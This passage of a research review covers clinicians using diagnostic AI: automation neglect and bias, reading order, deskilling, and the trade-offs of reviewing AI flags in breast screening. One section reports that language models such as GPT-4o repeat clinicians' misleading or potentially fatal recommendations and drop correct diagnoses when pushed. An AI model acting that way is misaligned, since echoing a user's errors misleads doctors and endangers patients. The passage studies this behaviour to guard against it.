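The amount of underweighting is less certain than these figures suggest, because people don't all use a probability slider the same way. When a radiologist says 10%, perhaps 20% of such patients have the finding. The team repeated the analysis after correcting the radiologists' own probabilities for this, and got b = 0.60 and d = 0.64. With these values, radiologists underweight both pieces of evidence and give only slightly more weight to their own. The radiologist in the example would reach about 60% and act on the flag. The version of the formula that ignores overlap still fitted best after the correction, so the evidence that radiologists ignore overlap is stronger than the evidence for automation neglect.

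### Counting the same evidence twice

Underweighting can't explain why the AI made some readings worse. Suppose a radiologist gives the AI's output too little weight but makes no other mistake. Each output moves their probability estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. If the estimate still moves enough to change their decision, an ideal reasoner would have changed the decision too. The radiologist therefore misses some of the AI's benefit, but any change they make because of it is a good one.

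Agarwal and colleagues prove this for radiologists who weight their own reading correctly (d = 1). When d is 0.88, there is a small exception. A radiologist who starts at 32% would move to 34% after seeing an AI output that carried no information, and so would cross the one-third threshold. This can happen only to someone who was already close to the threshold.

Ignoring overlap is a more serious problem. For example, a radiologist might notice a faint shadow on an X-ray and put the chance of disease at 30%, just below the threshold for follow-up. The AI's output has a likelihood ratio of 4 when considered alone, but here it reflects the same shadow and adds no new information. An ideal reasoner would stay at 30% and not recommend follow-up. A radiologist who treats the output as fresh evidence counts the shadow twice, and giving it full weight raises the estimate to 63%. Even with the low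 weight that the team estimated, the radiologist would reach about 40% and recommend follow-up.

Ignoring overlap can move a radiologist in the wrong direction. In this experiment, the panel found disease in about 15% of the judgements. Suppose the AI gives a patient a 30% chance of a finding, but the radiologist has seen a shadow that would normally lead the AI to give 60%. The radiologist should become less worried, because 30% is lower than the shadow would predict. A radiologist who ignores overlap becomes more worried instead, because 30% is higher than average.

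When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their own estimates on average, whereas an ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

The team grouped the assessments by what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI's output as independent evidence, then looked at how the errors actually changed.

| Effect of ignoring overlap | Share of assessments | Change in average error with the AI |
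|---|---|---|
| Evidence points the right way and isn't exaggerated | 25.1% | 9.5 points lower |
| Evidence points the right way but is exaggerated | 52.4% | 3.2 points higher |
| Evidence points the wrong way | 22.5% | 4.2 points higher |

The AI helped a good deal in a quarter of the assessments and did a little harm in the rest, so the average effect was close to zero. The changes add up to about 0.2 points when each is weighted by its share of the assessments.

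Radiologists who fear being sued for missing something might also misuse an AI's output by reporting whichever probability is higher, the AI's or their own. The team tested this rule, and it fitted less well. It can't explain why radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, which is where the AI helped most.

The radiologists had little chance of allowing for overlap between the AI's reading and their own, because they saw only percentages and nothing on the image showed what the AI was responding to. A program that marks the suspicious region gives the reviewer more information, since a mark on a shadow they have already considered should count for less than a mark somewhere they hadn't looked. The experiment didn't test whether reviewers use marks in this way. Agarwal and colleagues propose giving most cases either to the AI alone or to a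 radiologist who doesn't see its output.

### Which radiologists gain

About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI and the rest did the same or worse, so a hospital might want to know in advance who will benefit. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for predictors among 140 of the radiologists, using all 15 findings for which the AI gave a probability. Neither years of experience, chest specialisation nor previous use of AI tools predicted who benefited.

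Weaker radiologists do not clearly gain more from AI than stronger ones. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Measuring both on the same cases seems to show that weaker radiologists gain most, but a radiologist who happens to read some cases badly without the AI will probably do better on them next time, with or without help. The AI's accuracy mattered more, and the radiologists' readings tended to get worse when its output was wrong.

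Another possibility is that the benefit of AI depends on how well radiologists know their own accuracy. Someone who is right 90% of the time and 90% confident on average is well calibrated, and has a sound basis for deciding when to listen to the AI. If they were 98% confident on average, they would listen too rarely. The economist Daniel Martin and his colleagues had already found that when members of the public judged people's ages from photographs, better-calibrated participants gained more from an AI than equally accurate but less well-calibrated ones. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) tested whether this was also true of the 227 radiologists.

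When each judgement was scored as simply right or wrong, radiologists' average accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it. Both figures are high partly because most of the 15 findings are rare, so a radiologist is usually right to say they are absent. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained an extra 0.49 percentage points from the AI, almost as much as the average gain of 0.52 points. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, the less accurate ones gained more.

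Calibration alone did not predict how much radiologists gained from AI assistance. Better-calibrated radiologists also tended to be more accurate, which left them less room to improve and cancelled out the benefit of their calibration. A hospital that chose radiologists for AI assistance by calibration alone would do no better than choosing at random. Agarwal and colleagues cite Martin's result as showing that better-calibrated radiologists gain more, but they omit the condition that the radiologists being compared are equally accurate.

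The evidence is also fairly weak. Martin did not register the analysis in advance, and neither relationship was statistically significant when he limited the analysis to a list of 140 radiologists meant to match the group Yu and colleagues studied. The analysis also does not show that teaching radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help them use AI.

### From the experiment to the hospital

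CheXpert dates from 2019, and Agarwal and colleagues released the first version of their study in 2023. Hospitals can now buy more accurate software, which could change the results. A more accurate AI makes fewer errors for radiologists to follow, but its flags also deserve more weight, so a radiologist who underweights them misses a larger gain in accuracy.

Other studies have found that AI helps people read X-rays. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026) covers four studies that compared readers with and without AI, and reports sensitivity gains of 3.6 to 13 percentage points. It reports higher AUCs only for readers who were not radiologists, and they probably had more to learn from the software. Higher sensitivity may also come with more false alarms. Still, these results are a good reason not to assume that AI assistance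 never helps on average.

The formula may also work less well for a plain alert than for a percentage. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 US residents photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. An AI then told them only whether the person was more likely to be over or under 21. The estimated weights were 0.51 for the AI and 0.78 for the participant's own judgement, which again suggests automation neglect. But the formula captured only 42% of the predictable variation in how participants changed their estimates, while simpler rules captured more than 90%.

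Participants moved furthest when the AI contradicted a confident judgement and hardly at all when it agreed with one, whereas the formula predicts that people who are nearly certain will hardly move. One rule that fits well is that people move a little more than halfway towards 50% when the AI contradicts them, so someone who starts at 10% would end at about 32%. This AI was not very accurate, and someone who applied Bayes' rule and assumed no overlap would have reached only 23%, so people in this situation were giving the AI too much weight.

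The participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task, and radiologists may behave differently. But the alert in the PRAIM screening study was much like this setup, because it appeared only when it contradicted the radiologist. The weights from the chest X-ray experiment are therefore a poor guide to how radiologists respond to such alerts.

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment were also new to this AI and were reading old cases, so no patient's care depended on their answers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in a large hospital system that introduced software to detect blood clots in the lungs. When the software suspects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue, shows an orange alert and highlights the suspicious region.

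The radiologists rejected 30% of the flags in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. Individual radiologists still differed, with some rejecting half of the flags and others accepting nearly all of them. Some automation neglect may therefore fade as people get used to the software.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall in the rejection rate. The radiologists may have seen what happened to their patients and learned that the flags were usually right. Or they may have slipped into agreeing with the software without checking as carefully. Either would lower the rate, so the fall alone doesn't show which happened.

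## What keeps a reviewer's judgement independent

By their second year with the blood-clot software, the radiologists were rejecting only 12% of its flags, though they could reject any of them. A radiologist can be free to reject a flag without having formed their own view of the finding, and the rejection rate doesn't show which radiologists had done so.

A high rate of agreement with an AI doesn't show that clinicians judged independently. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians could see an AI's list of likely diagnoses. They chose a diagnosis from the list 84.2% of the time. The list may have been good, or the clinicians may seldom have looked beyond it, and we can't tell which without knowing what they thought before they saw the list.

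Forming a view before seeing the software's answer matters because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one saw or thought first. A reviewer who anchors on that answer repeats its mistakes, but one who anchors on their own first conclusion may dismiss a correct flag.

### Three orders of reading

In Germany's PRAIM study, the radiologist searched the whole image and made a first judgement before the AI showed an alert and marked part of the image, so the AI's finding could not influence that judgement or narrow the initial search. The drawbacks are that a second look at some cases takes time and that people don't like reopening a question they have just settled.

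Other programs show the image and the marks together. This should be quicker because the clinician looks only once, but they never find out what they would have concluded alone. The marks may also draw attention away from the rest of the image.

Anchoring on the software should be strongest when the clinician sees its answer before looking at the case. A worklist that moves suspicious scans to the top is a mild form of this, because a scan's place in the queue is already a hint. Any time saved by showing the answer first probably comes from cases that the software classifies as normal, where a clinician has least reason to search carefully. Sweden's MASAI trial combined the two orders by showing clinicians the software's score before they read the scan and its marks afterwards.

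*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites two experiments suggesting that software can make people search less thoroughly. In one, doctors performing colonoscopies moved their eyes less when a program was marking polyps for them. In the other, people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. The mammogram result raises a concern about having clinicians search before they see the AI's findings, since a radiologist who knows that an alert will follow may search less carefully the first time.

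### How far a wrong answer pulls

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured how much radiologists anchor on the software by deliberately giving them wrong answers. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

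| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The radiologists never rated the same images without an AI suggestion, so some of the fall in accuracy may have come from harder cases. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, treats simulated reading experiments as evidence that needs confirming.

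In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without, so unaided readings are available for comparison. On scans where the AI flagged an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. The numbers are small, but they point the same way as the mammogram results.

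A clinician can also read an image correctly and still act on the software's mistake. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, trainees changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases where the AI's estimate was wrong but their own BI-RADS rating was right. Recording a clinician's reading before the flag appears would not prevent this, because the trainees' readings were correct.

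### What changes when the clinician goes first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two of the orders using 19 veterinary radiologists at a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output alongside the image. The other eight recorded their answers first, then saw the output and could change them. The reference standard was the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists.

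Radiologists who saw the AI's flags from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing them. The gap came mostly from findings that were not urgent. For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%, perhaps because the radiologists examined them more carefully.

Seeing the AI's flag from the start, rather than after giving their own answer, made radiologists agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. On findings that experts seldom disagree about, radiologists who saw the flag from the start were slightly more accurate than those who answered first when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). They reported 7% of unflagged findings, against 8% in the other group, so there was little sign that they neglected what the AI had not flagged. Answering first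 took no longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray.

The radiologists who answered first kept their judgement independent but gained very little from the software. They revised only about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion.

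Judging first doesn't always make people so reluctant to change their minds. In PRAIM, radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts that contradicted a judgement they had just made. Those alerts were rare, pointed to a particular region and required an answer. The veterinary radiologists clicked a button to reveal 33 estimates at once and could move on without responding to any. These differences may matter as much as whether the person or the AI goes first, though the two studies also differ in patients, software and task.

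### First or second opinion

Newer experiments have used language models that suggest diagnoses from a written case. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then gave the AI their answers and could revise them after seeing its response. The doctors who graded the answers did not know which group had written them.

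The doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% with the AI as a second opinion and 85% with the AI as a first opinion. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, since the trial was large enough to detect only a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher. This group averaged 631 seconds per case, and the AI-second group averaged 688. The difference in time became significant only after the team excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions.

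After doctors received the AI's second opinion, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI could therefore lead them to abandon good answers, but it helped much more often than it harmed.

These results are weaker evidence for showing the AI first than they seem. The AI alone averaged 87%, at least as high as either group, so anything that made doctors agree with it more would tend to raise their scores, even if they were only copying its answers. Review is meant to catch the cases where the AI is wrong, and a test in which it is usually right gives little evidence of whether doctors can do that.

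In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested PULSE, a medical language model that searches published research before answering, on 82 difficult hormone-disorder cases. PULSE alone listed the correct diagnosis first in 57% of cases, while five junior specialists averaged 35%. When those specialists reviewed its output after diagnosing each case themselves, their accuracy rose to between 48% and 56%. Each corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses. They rarely gave up a correct diagnosis for one of PULSE's wrong ones, and all five were more accurate overall.

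Another three junior specialists and three residents had PULSE's output while working out their diagnoses. They were about as accurate as the doctors who went first, but agreed with PULSE less. The correlation between their answers and PULSE's ranged from 0.29 to 0.75, compared with 0.72 to 0.88 for that group. Fogliato and colleagues found the opposite.

The groups contained different doctors, some of them less experienced, so the order may not explain the difference. The task may also matter. A rare disease is easier to recognise than to think of, so a doctor often has good reason to switch once someone names it. A radiologist gains less from a second look at a shadow they have already dismissed. Asking clinicians to judge first records their unaided view in both settings, but how readily they change it seems to depend on what the software gives them to check.

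### When the clinician influences the software

A language model asked for a second opinion may repeat the doctor's diagnosis if it sees that diagnosis first. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently of the doctor's answers, then checked a sample of 58 cases. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen the doctor's answers, compared with 3% when it answered first.

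Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They gave 21 versions of eight language models 61 published hospital cases, first alone and then with a clinician's notes. Some notes included an expert's list of diagnoses that contained the correct one. Others left out the correct diagnosis and recommended steps that an inexperienced doctor might take.

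Expert notes raised the rate at which the models listed the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this gain must be copying, because the notes contained the answer. Misleading notes lowered the rate by an average of 5.4 points, but the effect varied widely between models. The rate fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and hardly at all for Gemini 3 Pro.

GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the recommendations that doctors had rated as potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting repeated 11%. A second opinion like this is worse than none, because the doctor may take the repetition as confirmation.

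A model that resists a doctor's mistakes may also resist the doctor's corrections, so a model that never changes its answer isn't the solution either. When Lopez and colleagues argued for the correct diagnosis, GPT-4o always dropped its wrong one, but it also dropped a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when they argued for a plausible alternative. GPT-5 with reasoning turned on dropped a correct diagnosis only 6 to 7% of the time, but it accepted a valid correction only 26 to 28% of the time.

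The simplest protection is to get the model's answer before showing it the doctor's view. The doctor can also answer before seeing the model's. Where the model has to see the doctor's view first, telling it that the doctor is unsure helps. In the three models tested, this recovered the correct diagnoses lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of expert ones. Another method is to run a case 20 times and keep only the recommendations that appear in more than half of the answers. Across all the models, this cut the repetition of potentially fatal advice from 32.1% to 5.3% and kept 73.1% of the helpful steps.

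Programs such as Transpara don't have this problem, because they analyse the images without knowing what the radiologist thinks.

### Too many alerts, too few cancers

A reviewer who starts out checking every flag may develop alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts because so many of them have been unimportant. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions and found that doctors overrode 49 to 96% of the warnings. Many of those decisions were correct, but a doctor who has rightly dismissed dozens of warnings may dismiss the next one without reading it. Raising the threshold for a flag reduces this risk, but it also means missing more disease.

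A similar problem occurs even without software when a disease is rare among the cases reviewed. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped test mammograms into radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a set where half the women had cancer. People who seldom find anything become less ready to decide that they have found something.

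Software that sorts mammograms changes how often a radiologist finds cancer. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* raises the possibility that reading a list with more cancers than usual will shift a radiologist's threshold without their noticing. The reverse could happen with a list the software has marked as normal, because a radiologist who reads thousands of these examinations and almost never finds a cancer will have little reason to expect one in the next.

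### Does using AI erode skill?

If clinicians lose the ability to detect disease without software, they also lose the ability to notice when the software is wrong. Budzyń and colleagues looked for such a loss in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres. The centres introduced polyp-detecting software at the end of 2021 and used it on some days but not others. Looking only at examinations done without AI, the team compared the three months before the introduction with the three months after, measuring the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

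When the doctors worked without AI, the share of patients in whom they found adenomas fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) before the software arrived to 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. On days when they used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than before it arrived. If the fall is real, trials that compare AI with unaided doctors may exaggerate its benefit, because some of the unaided doctors have become worse through using it.

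There are good reasons to doubt that the AI caused the fall. The study was observational, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the study had no data on how long they spent looking. The patients were also slightly younger in the second period, although the fall remained after the team adjusted for age and sex. The biggest falls were at the centres with the highest starting rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

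The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Three months is also a short time for doctors with decades of experience to forget what a polyp looks like. A drop in attention is more plausible, because someone used to waiting for a box on the screen may search less actively when no box will appear. In their reply to critics, the researchers called the work "hypothesis-generating".

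In a later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after they used AI. The researchers counted in how many of 5,013 examinations the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
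| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the AI. Once they stopped using it, their detection rate, adjusted for differences between patients, was about the same as before, so they had neither lost nor gained skill. The experienced doctors' rates did not change significantly at any stage. Their odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. The corresponding Polish estimate was 0.69. The two studies counted different growths, but the Norwegian result makes a loss as large as the Polish one look unlikely.

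The Norwegian study doesn't rule out a loss of skill among doctors who come to depend on the software. Its experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Three of the inexperienced doctors each did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, so there is little data on their performance.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* discusses a third study, which covered more than 4,700 examinations at a single centre over three years. Detection without AI did not decline there, and doctors who started with high detection rates improved. Some of the study's researchers had developed the software. Together, the colonoscopy studies give more reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance than to assume it will deteriorate.

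### Testing the remedies

A locked first reading, which the clinician can't change after seeing the flag, keeps the flag from influencing the initial judgement. It also records what the clinician thought unaided, which may matter to jurors. The veterinary experiment suggests that locking the first reading need not take longer, but that clinicians may then ignore good advice. The lock works best if clinicians have to respond when the software disagrees with them, as in PRAIM, and if they don't do the first reading less carefully because they expect help.

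Hospitals could require a written reason whenever a clinician rejects a flag. Auditors could then review those reasons, but the requirement could also encourage agreement, especially from tired radiologists, if accepting a flag takes only a click. Asking for a brief reason for either decision would remove that incentive. Sending disagreements between the AI and the clinician to another reader would avoid relying on the same clinician to reconsider.

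Showing the software's confidence does little to help clinicians judge how much weight a flag deserves if they respond mainly to the warning symbol next to the figure. Fogliato and colleagues displayed a confidence percentage for every finding and added a red triangle once it reached 60%. Among radiologists who saw this output from the start, 20% of findings just below the threshold got a positive report, compared with 48% of those just above it. The confidence percentages were nearly the same in both groups of findings, so most of the jump must have come from the triangle. Among radiologists who answered before seeing the output, the jump was smaller, from 25% to 40%.

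Explanations of the AI's advice have also been a disappointing safeguard. They help a reviewer only if they point to something the reviewer can check. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm. It also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which written explanations made doctors more likely to agree with an AI's diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors.

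Training clinicians in the weaknesses of AI is not enough to keep their judgement independent. Sánchez reports a trial in which a language model's wrong advice still misled doctors who had such training. They might have done worse without the training, but a hospital can't assume that it will stop reviewers from following wrong advice.

A hospital could measure the problem directly by occasionally inserting an old scan with a known answer and a deliberately false flag, then removing it before anyone acted on the report. This would help explain why the radiologists in the blood-clot study came to reject fewer flags. If they still rejected the false ones, they had probably learned when to trust the software, but if they accepted them, they had stopped checking. Old scans with a known clot and no flag would test whether they still searched for clots themselves. The tests would take up reading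 time, and hospitals would need to make sure that no test result reached a real patient's record.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, propose regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. They argue that some loss of practice is acceptable if clinicians use the time for something more valuable, as long as they can still recognise when the software is wrong. For a hospital whose software detects more than its clinicians do, switching it off during real examinations could mean missing disease in those patients. Simulation avoids that cost, though people who know they are being tested may search harder than they do on an ordinary afternoon.

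## Correct flags dismissed and false flags caught

A reviewer's independent judgement of the software's flags helps patients only if the reviewer accepts a larger share of the true flags than of the false ones. Hospitals can easily count the false flags that reviewers accept, because further tests come back clear, but the true flags that reviewers dismiss are much harder to count.

### The Google NHS arbitration study

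*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's software as a replacement for the second reader in double reading. The British study used old mammograms, and its researchers knew which women had later developed cancer, so they could count both the correct flags that clinicians dismissed and the false flags they caught. Several of the researchers work at Google, and a British public research body paid for the study.

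The researchers selected 50,000 women from two London screening centres, about half from each. The software could not process the images of 8.7% of them, for example because of breast implants. That left 45,602 women, 723 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. The original screening found 352 of the cancers, 136 were interval cancers, and the next screening round found 235.

The team ran two versions of double reading on the same women. The human version used the two original readers' recorded decisions, and the AI version replaced the second reader's decision with the software's. One centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, while the other sent every woman whom either reader wanted to recall. These rules produced 8,732 arbitrations, which 22 experienced readers handled in pairs. Each pair looked at the woman's current and earlier images, then saw the software's marks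 and the first reader's opinion, and decided whether to recall her. Only 584 of the arbitrations involved a woman with cancer.

After arbitration, the AI version was non-inferior, meaning that it was not worse by more than five percentage points, the margin the team had set in advance. It found 49.2% of the cancers, compared with 48.0% for the human version, and cleared 96.8% of healthy women (its specificity), compared with 96.5%. The margin was generous for specificity, since a five-point fall would have more than doubled the false alarms, but the actual figures were so close that this hardly matters. The AI version needed 46% fewer first and second readings and 53% more arbitrations. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time fell by 36% at one centre and 44% at the other.

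The software saved a lot of work without making screening less accurate. But it did not lead to cancers being found noticeably earlier, because arbitrators dismissed most of its extra detections. In the table, "before arbitration" means that at least one of the two readers, or the software, flagged the woman for recall.

| | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
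|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening found at the time | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next round | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Healthy women cleared | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The software flagged about 440 of the 723 women with cancer and 3,124 healthy women. In arbitration, the readers overruled it on 2,307 of the healthy women and on 93 women who had cancer: 13 whose cancers screening had found at the time, 28 with interval cancers and 52 whose cancers appeared at the next round. The readers therefore upheld roughly 79% of its true flags and 26% of its false ones.

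The 79% is an average of two very different figures. The readers overruled only about 4% of the software's correct flags on cancers that the original screening had found, but about three quarters of those on interval and next-round cancers. Arbitration therefore removed most of the flags that could have led to an earlier diagnosis.

Acting on all 93 flags would not necessarily have found 93 cancers. Experts marked the true position of the cancer for 84 of these women. The software marked the right place for 44 of them, but also marked healthy tissue in 20 of those 44. For another four women, who had more than one cancer, it found one and missed another. For the remaining 36, its marks were in the wrong place. A recall for the wrong part of the breast usually brings more imaging, which can still lead to a diagnosis but does not guarantee one.

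### A break-even calculation

Whether arbitration was worth those missed cancers depends on how many needless recalls are acceptable to avoid missing one cancer. In an invented example, software flags 312 women whom clinicians would otherwise have cleared. Of these, 12 have cancer and 300 are healthy. Reviewers accept half of the true flags and a tenth of the false ones.

| What the clinic does with the flags | Cancers found | Needless recalls |
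|---|---|---|
| Ignores all of them | 0 | 0 |
| Has a clinician review each one | 6 | 30 |
| Recalls every flagged woman | 12 | 300 |

Compared with recalling everyone, review prevents 270 needless recalls but misses 6 more cancers, or one for every 45 recalls prevented. Compared with ignoring the software, it finds 6 more cancers but causes 30 more needless recalls, or 5 for every cancer found. Leaving aside the reviewers' time, review is therefore the best of the three policies when a missed cancer counts for more than 5 needless recalls but less than 45.

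In general, let T be the number of true flags and F the number of false ones. Reviewers accept a share a of the true flags and a share b of the false ones. A missed case of disease counts for k needless recalls, and R is the cost of the reviewers' time, also measured in needless recalls. Review is better than acting on every flag when:

k × T × (1 − a) + R < F × (1 − b)

The left side is the missed disease and working time that result from review, and the right side is the number of needless recalls that review prevents. In the example, if we count reviewing one flag as a twentieth of a needless recall, R is about 16. The upper limit then falls from 45 to about 42, and the lower limit rises from 5 to nearly 8.

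The result depends heavily on how many true flags the reviewers recognise. If they accepted four fifths of them instead of half, review would lose only 2.4 cancers on average, and the upper limit would rise to about 112. If they accepted the same share of true and false flags, both limits would be 25, the ratio of false flags to true ones. Whatever the value of k, a clinic would then do at least as well by recalling every flagged woman or none of them. Reviewers would accept equal shares if the flags depended on a pattern they couldn't see and they had no other information about the patients.

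In the London study, the readers prevented 2,307 needless recalls and overruled 93 correct flags, a ratio of about 25 to one. The ratio is about 48 to one if we count only the 48 women for whom the software had correctly located at least one cancer. Review was therefore better than acting on every flag if a missed cancer counts for less than about 25 needless recalls, or about 48 by the narrower count.

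Reasonable people could disagree about whether one missed cancer outweighs 25 needless recalls. A needless recall usually means worry and more imaging, and sometimes a biopsy. The missed cancers were mostly diagnosed later, by up to about three years, and for some slow-growing ones the delay may have made no difference. In the human version of the pathway, screening recalled between four and five healthy women for each woman with cancer. The most borderline recalls in any programme find fewer cancers than the average recall, so the programme must already accept more than four or five needless recalls to avoid missing one more cancer, but 25 would be a large increase. Acting on every AI flag would also have raised the recall rate from 3.9% to about 9%, which few clinics could cope with.

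Reviewing the software's flags was clearly better than ignoring them. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that software in the GEMINI study flagged 1,345 women for an extra review. Reviewers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, or four needless recalls for each cancer. In the Hungarian service that Ng and colleagues studied, the extra review led to 70 more recalls and found 24 cancers, or about two needless recalls for each cancer. These figures don't show how many of the women whose flags were dismissed had cancer, so they can't establish whether review was better than acting on every flag.

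### Earlier images and misplaced marks

Reviewers can separate true flags from false ones most easily when they know something the software doesn't use. In mammography this is usually how the breast looked in earlier images. A shadow that hasn't changed for years, for example, is probably harmless. The GEMINI reviewers dismissed more than half of the extra flags after looking at earlier images. About 90% of the extra reviews took no longer than a routine reading.

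Earlier images can also lead readers to dismiss a cancer that grows slowly. The London readers overruled the software on 93 women with cancer. Of these women, 75% had earlier images, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI version. But this probably explains only some of the dismissals. When there were earlier images, readers reported that these had changed their decision for 66% of the overruled cancers, only slightly more than the 60% for arbitrated cases in general.

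False marks may also have led readers to dismiss correct ones. The software put an average of 1.27 false marks on the images of women for whom readers overruled it, compared with 0.52 for women with cancer overall. A reader who sees that one mark is on harmless tissue has some reason to doubt the mark beside it. In a survey afterwards, 12 of 21 readers complained that the software flagged too many calcifications, specks of calcium that are often harmless.

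The readers also had little help telling a strong flag from a weak one. The software drew boxes but showed no scores, so a finding it rated as almost certain looked the same as one that had barely crossed the threshold. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, and the group's training was a ten-minute video, 100 example cases and a short pilot.

Xi and Golden conclude from the 93 cases that researchers should work to build readers' trust and make the software's results easier to explain. However, readers who trusted every flag more would accept more of the false ones as well as more of the true ones. Warren and colleagues suggest more specific changes, including fewer false marks, software that analyses earlier images, and feedback to readers on which flagged women turned out to have cancer. These could help readers accept more true flags without accepting more false ones.

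### New scanners and new patients

A clinician's review is especially valuable when software moves to a hospital where it works less well. In Kelly and colleagues' silent test at two London services, Google's software at first flagged far too many women. It still ranked them as well as it had on the older images, with an AUC of 0.98 for individual breasts. The threshold was wrong because the images or the women had changed between 2016 and 2023.

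Reviewers can dismiss most of the false flags that such a change produces, but they have to review them all and will wrongly accept some. In the invented example, if false flags doubled to 600 and reviewers still accepted a tenth, there would be another 300 flags to review and 60 needless recalls instead of 30. If reviewers became more sceptical of every flag in response, they would prevent some of these recalls but miss more cancers.

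If the software starts to miss more disease, no extra flags appear to alert anyone. Clinicians in flag-and-review still read every image, so they can find what the software has missed, provided they haven't come to rely on it. In a programme where the software replaces the second reader, only one person is left to catch its misses.

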